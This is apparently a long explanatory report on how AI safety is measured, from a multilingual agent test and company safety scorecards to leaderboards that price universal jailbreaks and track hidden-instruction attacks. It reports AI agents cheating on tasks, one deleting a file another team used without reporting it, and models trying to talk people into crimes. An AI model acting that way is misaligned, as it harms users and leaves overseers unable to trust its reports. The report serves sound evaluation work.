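Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation, some pass rates had reached about 99%. The new rates reflect more than safety, because an agent could fail an ordinary task by refusing it or by using a tool wrongly. In English, about 30% of ordinary tasks ended in a failure of execution. Other flaws made the agents look safer than they were. Some agents escaped an attack by luck, copying out the planted instruction without recognising it as an instruction. A few remarked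 that they seemed to be in a simulation.

Model A's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages. With 156 tasks and a single run, the margin of error for one language is about 8 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole range. But the differences are also hard to interpret because each institute marked the answers in its own languages. A low score in one language could mean that the agent behaved worse, the translation was faulty or the markers were stricter. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that the agent needed, which made the tool fail.

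Some markers thought an agent could send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, while others considered this a leak. Some always chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. Australia, Japan and South Korea usefully checked Singapore's marks in English, but to tell whether low marks came from strict markers or unsafe agents, the network would need several institutes to mark the same answers independently in more than one language.

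Two language models also marked the answers, and their verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The automated judges were usually more lenient. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, and one judge labelled a response an outright refusal even though its own output stated that the agent had begun the harmful task. But in Mandarin Chinese, both models were stricter than the human markers. These results show why a benchmark needs fresh human checks for each new language and type of task, but they don't give an error rate for AILuminate, whose judges are specially adjusted and assess simpler material.

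The disagreement figures also leave out the cases that people marked as impossible to assess. An institute that used this option freely would have removed many of the hardest cases, which would have made its automated judges look more accurate.

Some institutes experimented with changes to the test. France noticed that the automated judge was instructed to work out whether a request was malicious, which the testers already knew, and wrote a version without that step. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers. It ran the test five times at each of eleven temperatures and found no significant effect on safety. A country repeating the test would therefore do better to work on clearer marking rules than to try many temperatures.

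The joint test ran two models on 156 tasks in nine languages, for a total of about 2,800 attempts. People had to read through these to check what the agents had done. Sharing the work between governments gave each of them access to native speakers it might not otherwise have had.

For most members of the network, a disputed mark affects only a research report. But the AI Office may have to use similar marks to justify an order to a company, and the company's lawyers will ask why one tester marked an email to a doctor as a leak when another considered it sensible. The contractors writing the AI Office's standard procedures will need to decide how to mark such cases before the tests begin.

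## Scorecards of companies: the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Government testers rarely compare companies in public, so non-profits and universities do it instead. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers started in 2023, grades only how much developers disclose.

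### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains. Each domain has several indicators, which are sets of facts about a company, such as whether it pays outsiders who find flaws in its models.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, uplift studies, outside testers, rewards for finding flaws |
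| Current harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, protection against retraining, watermarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The company's published rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks, and who enforces them |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection of whistleblowers |
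| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary agreements, incident reports, positions on regulation |

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about things companies seldom disclose, such as their whistleblowing policies and use of unreleased models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey.

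Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute asked them to use fixed standards and not to rank the companies against each other. In the first edition, for example, a C in risk assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and a D meant the company's tests were too weak to show how large the risks were.

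Letter grades become numbers on the American scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gives the domain scores, so readers can check the sum. Anthropic's overall score that year was

(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) / 6 = 2.13.

Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, so the four existential safety indicators together carry as much weight as the ten information sharing indicators.

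### Scores in four editions

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
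| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| *Full survey answers* | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

No company has scored above a C+ on the AI Safety Index. The six companies that appear in all four editions averaged 1.25 in the first, 1.57 in the second, 1.74 in the third and 1.63 in the fourth. The largest rise came in the second edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), which also changed the method most. It replaced the 42 indicators with an updated set of 33, and two of the seven reviewers left while one joined. Some of the rise may therefore come from the new method.

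Later editions kept most of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety and three indicators about voluntary agreements. The July 2026 edition added the indicators on serious incidents and military use.

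DeepSeek's scores show how unstable the ratings can be. Its score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 within five months and then fell to 0.47. The only progress the institute listed for the company in December 2025 was that employees spoke more openly about the risks of advanced AI and that the company had helped write standards. In the same edition, the institute for the first time gave reviewers a summary of Chinese AI law, so that they would not mark Chinese companies down merely for publishing fewer voluntary policies. Z.ai's score rose by half a point at the same time. The summary probably explains part of both companies' gains, but not their later falls, because the institute kept it in the next edition.

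Small changes matter even less. In July 2026, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, below the 2.3 cut-off for a C+, so its grade dropped to a C, though the text of the edition still calls it a C+. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a B to a C, the overall score falls by 0.04, which is more than OpenAI lost.

### What companies changed after the index asked

The clearest effect of the index is that more companies now answer its survey. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantive answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed the institute to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. OpenAI answered in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that December, and Meta in 2026. The institute publishes the answers in full, which makes new information public. Publicity was probably a stronger incentive to answer than the scoring, since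 the first edition lowered one domain grade by a single step for companies that did not engage, which reduced their overall score by only about 0.05.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that the rise in participation "shows that they care". He has an interest in saying so and gave no example. Participation has also stopped growing. xAI answered the first three surveys but not the fourth, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have never answered one.

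Whistleblowing policies are a better test, because the institute made a specific request about them. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, which it did after journalists revealed that its contracts restricted what former staff could say. The institute asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs in full too. By December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had described their policies in the survey, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own. By July 2026 Anthropic had published it. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared details or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline, and xAI had published nothing.

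The request and the order of events make it plausible that the index contributed to Anthropic's decision. But California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, protects whistleblowers at large AI developers and requires an internal channel for their reports. The law gave these companies a reason to improve their policies regardless of the grade they expected. A published policy is also weak evidence of how a company treats critics. The reviewers found that Meta's record contradicted its policy because it had enforced an agreement barring someone from criticising the company.

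The case is weaker for safety frameworks. The institute told xAI in July 2025 to strengthen its draft, and xAI published a finished framework five weeks later, on 20 August. But xAI had already promised one in 2024, when all six companies in the first index signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. Laws have since become a more important cause. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

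In December 2025 the institute urged Anthropic to use more independent evaluators. Anthropic's April 2026 policy provides for an outside reviewer to check about once a year whether the company has followed its own procedures. The recommendation may have influenced this provision, but so may the prospect of compulsory audits.

Companies mostly ignored the more demanding requests. In July 2025 the institute asked every company for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", to control the human-level or more capable AI it hoped to build. A year later the reviewers still found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the three highest scorers. In three editions of the index, the institute has asked Z.ai to publish a safety framework, and Z.ai has not yet done so.

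Praise from the institute has not always kept companies from dropping a practice. In July 2025 Anthropic was the only company that had run an uplift study on biological attacks with its flagship model. In July 2026 no company had run one on the model that the index graded. The institute also praised Anthropic in July 2025 for not training on users' conversations, but reported that December that the company had started to do so by default.

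### Companies weakened their pledges to pause

The retreat from promises to pause development is more serious. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The first index had an indicator for such "conditional pauses", and its reviewers already thought the companies' conditions were too vague.

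By July 2026, according to the panel, four leading companies had weakened or abandoned these pledges.

- Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. When it justifies going ahead, it may now compare its models and safeguards with those of its rivals. If this comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate trust must approve the decision.
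- OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models. It must say so publicly, judge that this does not raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the others'.
- Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta had also moved away from its commitments, though the panel's comment on this is brief.

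The argument for making a pause conditional on what rivals do is serious. If the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. The panel answers that every company can use this argument at once. If each will relax its safeguards when a rival does, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026), Russell said that companies had backed away from promising to release new systems only with suitable safety measures.

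In the weeks before that edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each said they supported having the option to slow or pause development. Both made any pause conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others could verify, and neither offered to stop first.

The index did not prevent the retreat, and its grades barely reflect it. The table shows the four companies' grades for safety frameworks, the domain that covers these pledges.

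| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C- |

Anthropic received its best grade in the edition in which a reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgments can be right, because Anthropic's framework had also become more detailed, with clearer responsibilities and an outside review, and the reviewers could weigh these gains against the weaker pledge. But a reader who looked only at the grades would have thought Anthropic's commitments were getting stronger. Anyone who cares most about whether a company will stop in a dangerous situation should read the comments and the framework itself.

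### Objections to the index, and replies

Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. When the fourth edition came out, Tegmark said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator used in the scoring is whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, but a company could disagree with that proposal and still run its laboratory carefully.

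The institute can reply that outsiders assign the grades and that it publishes the evidence they use, so anyone who distrusts the panel can regrade the same evidence. The statement is also only one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so it would account for a sixtieth of the overall score if indicators and domains were weighted equally.

A panel that is very worried about AI will probably grade every company harshly, which lowers the grades more than it changes their order. The ranking of the leading companies is therefore easier to defend than the claim that the best of them deserves only a C+. A panel that thought current models posed little danger might give Anthropic an A and still rank it above xAI.

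Because reviewers choose how to weight the indicators, two of them can read the same evidence and disagree if one cares more about benchmarks and the other about lawsuits. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far apart the reviewers were. Publishing the range of grades in each domain, without names, would show this and still protect the reviewers.

The weights of the six domains affect the ranking less at the top of the table than further down. In July 2026 Anthropic led in five domains and had the same letter grade as OpenAI in the sixth, risk assessment, so it would stay first under almost any set of weights. OpenAI's letter grade was at least as high as Google DeepMind's in every domain. Lower in the table, Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, and a little more weight on governance, where Alibaba Cloud did better, would reverse their places.

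Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models. The company said that its customers decide how to adapt a model and can add the safety controls they need, and that open models keep a few firms from deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The criticism is fair for some indicators, because a developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. But it doesn't excuse Mistral's other failing grades, since an open-weight developer can still test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. The 2024 reviewers also had reason to treat open weights as a risk, because users can easily remove the safeguards.

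The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure is much easier to grade than safety. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Its index leaves out some important practices, such as spending to protect model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. Only a few of the 37 indicators measure how models behave.

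In the first edition, a company could do well in the transparency and communication domain by being frank about having very few safeguards. Asked in the survey whether an internal body reviewed decisions to release powerful models, xAI answered "Not E's style", presumably a reference to its founder, Elon Musk. Asked about an internal audit team, the employee who filled in the form wrote "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". xAI scored zero for risk assessment but had the highest transparency and communication score of the six companies, at 2.23 against Anthropic's 1.63. The reviewers also had other reasons for that score, including xAI's support for a Californian safety bill.

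The Future of Life Institute replies that the index has a separate domain for demonstrated harms, and that outsiders cannot rely on safety measures they cannot check. That is a good reason to reward disclosure. But the benchmarks in that domain share the general weaknesses of safety benchmarks, and the institute says readers should treat their results as a minimum. The lawsuits and incidents it added in 2026 are closer to real harm, but companies with more users will tend to have more of both. The index gives a reasonable picture of how seriously companies take recognised risk-management practices, but much weaker evidence about which company's models are least likely to cause a disaster.

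### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford and other universities took a simpler approach. They asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer's flagship model and gave one point for each yes. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on, and the term covers image generators as well as chatbots. Of the questions, 32 concern what goes into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and 35 concern its distribution and use.

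This method leaves less to the grader's judgment than the AI Safety Index does, and critics can dispute a score question by question. But it weights all disclosures equally, so a company gets as much credit for reporting its energy use as for reporting how it tested for a dangerous capability. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also gives credit for disclosing bad practices, as a measure of transparency should, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe.

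| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | Meta, 54 | BigCode, 85 | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Amazon, 12 | Adobe, 33 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| How the researchers got the information | Searched public sources | Asked developers for reports | Used reports where developers sent them, searched for the rest |

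The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose by 21 points between the first two editions, which used the same 100 questions. For the second, the researchers asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 did. In these reports, developers made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 questions each. Without these disclosures, the 2024 average would have been about 41, only slightly higher than the year before.

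The average score of the seven companies in both editions rose from 37 to 54, so a change in who took part cannot be the main reason for the overall rise. It might explain part of it, because developers who expected a poor score could stay out in 2024. Asking companies for specific facts and publishing their answers evidently worked, but very unevenly. AI21 Labs, a smaller Israeli company, gained 50 points and Amazon gained 29, while Google gained 7, Meta 6 and OpenAI only 1.

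*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reported that the average score had fallen back by about 17 points. Much of the fall came from a change in which companies were scored, though the paper described it as a deterioration in transparency. Five developers that averaged 63 points in 2024 dropped out of the index, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49.

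New questions may also explain some of those 6 points. The researchers revised the indicators for 2025 and added questions about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. Developers have always said little about these topics, so a company could have lost points without withdrawing any information. To separate the two causes, the researchers would need to score the 2025 models on the old questions or compare only the questions that stayed the same.

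The average for the nine also hides large changes in both directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral from 55 to 18. New questions probably don't fully explain drops that large, since other companies gained under the same rules. Fewer companies also sent in reports, so the researchers relied more on what was already public, and the companies that stopped reporting did not keep the gains they had made when asked for information.

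IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may want to know where a model's training data came from before they accept the legal risk of using it. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest AI developers have a different incentive. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46, which is high enough to avoid embarrassment, and they may see little benefit in doing better.

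A company's scores on the two indexes can move in opposite directions. Between 2024 and December 2025, OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 on the transparency index but rose from 1.32 to 2.31 on the AI Safety Index. Meta's transparency score almost halved while its safety score rose from 0.65 to 1.10. These results are compatible because a company can publish a fuller safety framework while disclosing less about its training data. Neither index can therefore substitute for the other, and a company can usually cite one on which its score is improving.

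### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

A third scorecard grades companies against their own promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into specific criteria and searched for public evidence that each company had met them.

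OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with that score may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Such a company could still let an independent auditor inspect its defences and publish only the auditor's conclusion.

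Grading companies against promises they made voluntarily removes much of the argument about whether the grader is biased. The study was a single comparison, so it cannot show whether companies kept more of their promises after seeing their scores. A company could also score higher by promising less, for example by replacing a firm pledge to pause with a pledge to consider pausing, which is easier to keep.

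## Leaderboards of model safeguards

Company scorecards depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. Other organisations test the models themselves and rank them by how well their safeguards hold. The non-profit FAR.AI launched such a leaderboard in July 2026, and on 1 December two companies, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis, launched two more. The three leaderboards use different units and count different failures, so a reader can't simply average their results.

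### The price of breaking four models

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Developers had usually compared a new model's safeguards only with those of its predecessor, which doesn't help anyone choosing between companies. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models under the same conditions. Its software generated the attacks from known jailbreaks and sent several hundred thousand prompts asking for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

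Many jailbreaks work on only some requests. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as hacking. A model's score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's software, so a higher score means stronger safeguards.

In its simplest form, such a price depends on two numbers. If it costs c dollars to try out one candidate attack, and a share q of the candidates turn out to be universal, an attacker who tries them at random should expect to pay

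expected cost = c / q.

If each try costs $2 and one candidate in 100 works, the expected cost of finding one that works is $200. The results below come from the launch announcement and the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
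| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | About $58, or $24 for hacking alone |

FAR.AI describes the spread as more than a hundredfold. The gap from the two leaders is at least 240-fold for Grok 4.5 and at least fiftyfold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weaker models, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

Unlike the other two figures, the $14,000 is a lower limit. Suppose testers spend $2 on each of 9,000 candidates and none works. If 1 in 3,000 candidates were universal, the testers would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one, so they can be fairly confident that the price is above $6,000. If they had stopped after 4,500 tries, they could have claimed only $3,000, so the limit depends partly on how long the testers looked. The real price for Claude Fable 5 could be $15,000 or $15 million, and the test can't show which of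 the two leaders has the better safeguards.

### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI warns that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and should not be read as market prices. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. One who had to build similar software first would pay more, at least for the first model.

A skilled attacker might pay much less. The headline figures assume little effort or expertise, but a person who learns from each failure can focus on a model's weak points. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. If ten times as many candidates work, the formula gives a tenth of the price, so $278 would fall to about $28.

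Because the threshold is three quarters, a model would also look unbreakable on this measure even if one attack worked on 70% of requests. FAR.AI has a good reason to focus on reusable attacks, since somebody building a weapon needs answers to many questions. But a criminal who wants a single piece of malicious code needs only a jailbreak that works once.

A dollar figure is also a poor measure of the risk of getting caught. A developer that watches for suspicious accounts may deter an attacker who could easily afford the attack. Without such monitoring, $14,000 would be a small obstacle for a well-funded group planning mass murder.

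The price of breaking a model's safeguards also doesn't measure how useful its answers are. A model that costs $58 to break but gets the chemistry wrong may be less dangerous than one that costs $20,000 to break and gets it right.

### A floor instead of a rank

FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Version 1.0 lists common jailbreak techniques that a leading model should withstand, and ways of combining them. FAR.AI included only attacks that other developers' working products already defend against, so the developer of a model that fails can't argue that a defence was technically infeasible. Someone using well-known methods can readily get dangerous help from such a model. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure.

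A floor suits safeguards because an attacker can choose which model to attack. At July prices, an attacker who can use any of the four models pays $58. If Anthropic spent a year making Claude Fable 5 a hundred times harder to break, that attacker would still pay $58. If xAI matched the leaders and Google did nothing, the price would rise only to $278. The public gains most when the weakest models improve, but a ranking most rewards the companies at the top.

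Rankings also have weaknesses that a minimum standard avoids. Some model always comes last, even if all of them are good, and a developer can move up because a rival got worse. With a minimum standard, all models can pass or fail, but a company that meets it gets no credit for doing more. By publishing both, FAR.AI gives weak companies a target and strong ones something to compete for.

The weakest-model argument works best when the models are about equally capable. If the best model is much better at biology than the rest, attackers will want that one, and its own safeguards matter a great deal. Attackers can also turn to open-weight models, so a minimum level of safeguards for the models that companies run on their own servers protects the public only as far as those models can do things that open-weight models can't.

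Basing the standard on existing defences makes it achievable but also ties it to what the industry already does. If the best safeguards on the market were too weak to stop a determined terrorist, a model could pass and still be dangerous. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences change, so it will partly depend on how other models perform, as AILuminate's grades do. A developer could also train its model to resist the listed techniques and little else. FAR.AI kept some attacks in reserve and could use them to check whether a model that passes has really become harder to break.

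FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI, or use it to decide which models need the closest testing. Officials who did so would have to repeat the test often, because a developer can change the filters around a model without renaming it. FAR.AI also leads the European Union's contract on CBRN risks, so it may help set official thresholds for companies it ranks.

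A bad score alone doesn't give a company enough information to improve its safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive, argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. A leaderboard can publish the score and give details of the attacks privately to the developer, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Publishing the attacks would make them available to criminals too. A developer under pressure may block only the reported attacks and leave similar ones working, so the next round of testing should include attacks the developer hasn't seen.

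### Before and after: persuading people of harmful views

An older FAR.AI test, published in August 2025, covers several generations of models from some of the same companies. It measures whether a model will try to persuade someone of a given view, from a harmless preference for cake over pie to support for terrorism. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models had refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many had agreed to talk another person into committing it. Even the most cautious of four prominent models tried to persuade in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics.

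In February 2026 the team reported results for three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone on the plainly harmful topics. They also refused 15 to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or the weakening of human control over AI, which earlier models had almost never refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on the plainly harmful topics about 90% of the time, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only two of the twelve models in the 2025 study, both small and old, had tried more often.

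Google's result depends heavily on how much Gemini 3 Pro reasons before it answers. The 90% rate comes from tests with reasoning set to low. On the high setting, the rate fell to about 25%, below the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The wording of the prompt mattered less. Gemini 3 Pro still complied in 75% of cases after the team removed two sentences, one describing the exercise as research and one urging the model to try hard. The retest's title states that Gemini "worsened", which is true of the low setting but misleading for customers who use the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on every setting, so their results are easier to rely on.

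The rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were already falling within the 2025 results, and their newer models continued that trend, so the 2025 publication may not have caused the improvement. The two companies may have fixed the problem because of the test, or because they were strengthening refusals generally. FAR.AI had also released the code, so a developer could have trained its models on this test specifically. A retest with new topics would help distinguish real caution from familiarity with the questions.

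Google's record is even harder to explain by publicity. The rate at which its Pro models attempted persuasion rose and fell from one version to the next, with no overall trend. Its smaller Flash models attempted persuasion nearly every time in version 2.0, but much less often in version 3. If publication had pushed Google to act, we would expect both product lines to improve. More likely, Google wasn't checking each release for this behaviour, or was checking but had other priorities. The case shows that a developer can reduce the rate to almost nothing, but it gives little reason to think that publishing a result is enough to make one do so.

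The test counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found the model more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was better at manipulating them. Kowal and colleagues reply that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, and that Google had too few data points to rule out a real increase. They consider an increase the most likely explanation. Google's data can't show whether the increase is real, because the error bars covered almost the whole chart. A larger study on harmless topics would be more useful than further argument about this one.

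### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, compared with the four FAR.AI started with, although most have results on only some of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. The tracker covers safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, as well as how models behave when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks and keeps the items private to prevent contamination.

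Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. It has held 19 of these since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million in prizes. Of the 24 models in the competition of late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. The competitions bring in new ideas that a small team couldn't produce alone. One drawback is that the attacks may work better against the models they were developed on than against others.

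On the chemical and biological benchmarks, the score is the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. The last column below gives the share of ordinary tasks on which an AI agent cheated. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
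| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% rate is for a single attempt, and attackers can try again. If the attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have a 51% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at least once and a 95% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. The fourfold difference between the models on one attempt would shrink to less than twofold. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker may learn from failures or keep repeating an approach that can't work, and the developer may close the account. But the calculation shows why a rate per attempt makes every model on the list look safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

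The cheating test checks for reward hacking, in which an agent fools the scoring system or does something it shouldn't instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

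OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gaps between these two models and the leaders are too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps could be. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders means little.

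Models rank differently on different benchmarks, which an overall ranking would hide. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. On this evidence, a bank whose AI agents read thousands of emails from strangers might reasonably prefer a Gemini model, while a software company worried about agents cutting corners might choose one from OpenAI.

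Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them. It is also working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. So far the partnership hasn't spared Nvidia bad results. Its Nemotron model came last in the November competition, and hidden attacks on it succeeded 94.3% of the time. The tracker's changelog also mentions results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently with Gray Swan's own protection added. If so, Gray Swan is both judge and competitor, and an outside laboratory should repeat that test.

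### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis is a firm best known for comparing how capable AI models are. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that gives models credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type. A model that refuses everything therefore can't get top marks, although it could on AILuminate.

The index averages the two rates, giving more weight to refusing harmful requests. For example, if harmful requests counted for two thirds of a simple average, a chatbot that refused everything would score 67 out of 100.

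| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot P | 99% | 70% | 89 |
| Chatbot Q | 97% | 98% | 97 |

Q clearly beats P, although it gives harmful help three times as often. Many people would choose P if the harmful requests concern nerve gas, but most would choose Q if they concern petty fraud. Tests can't determine the weight, because it is a judgment about how much inconvenience to accept for a given reduction in danger.

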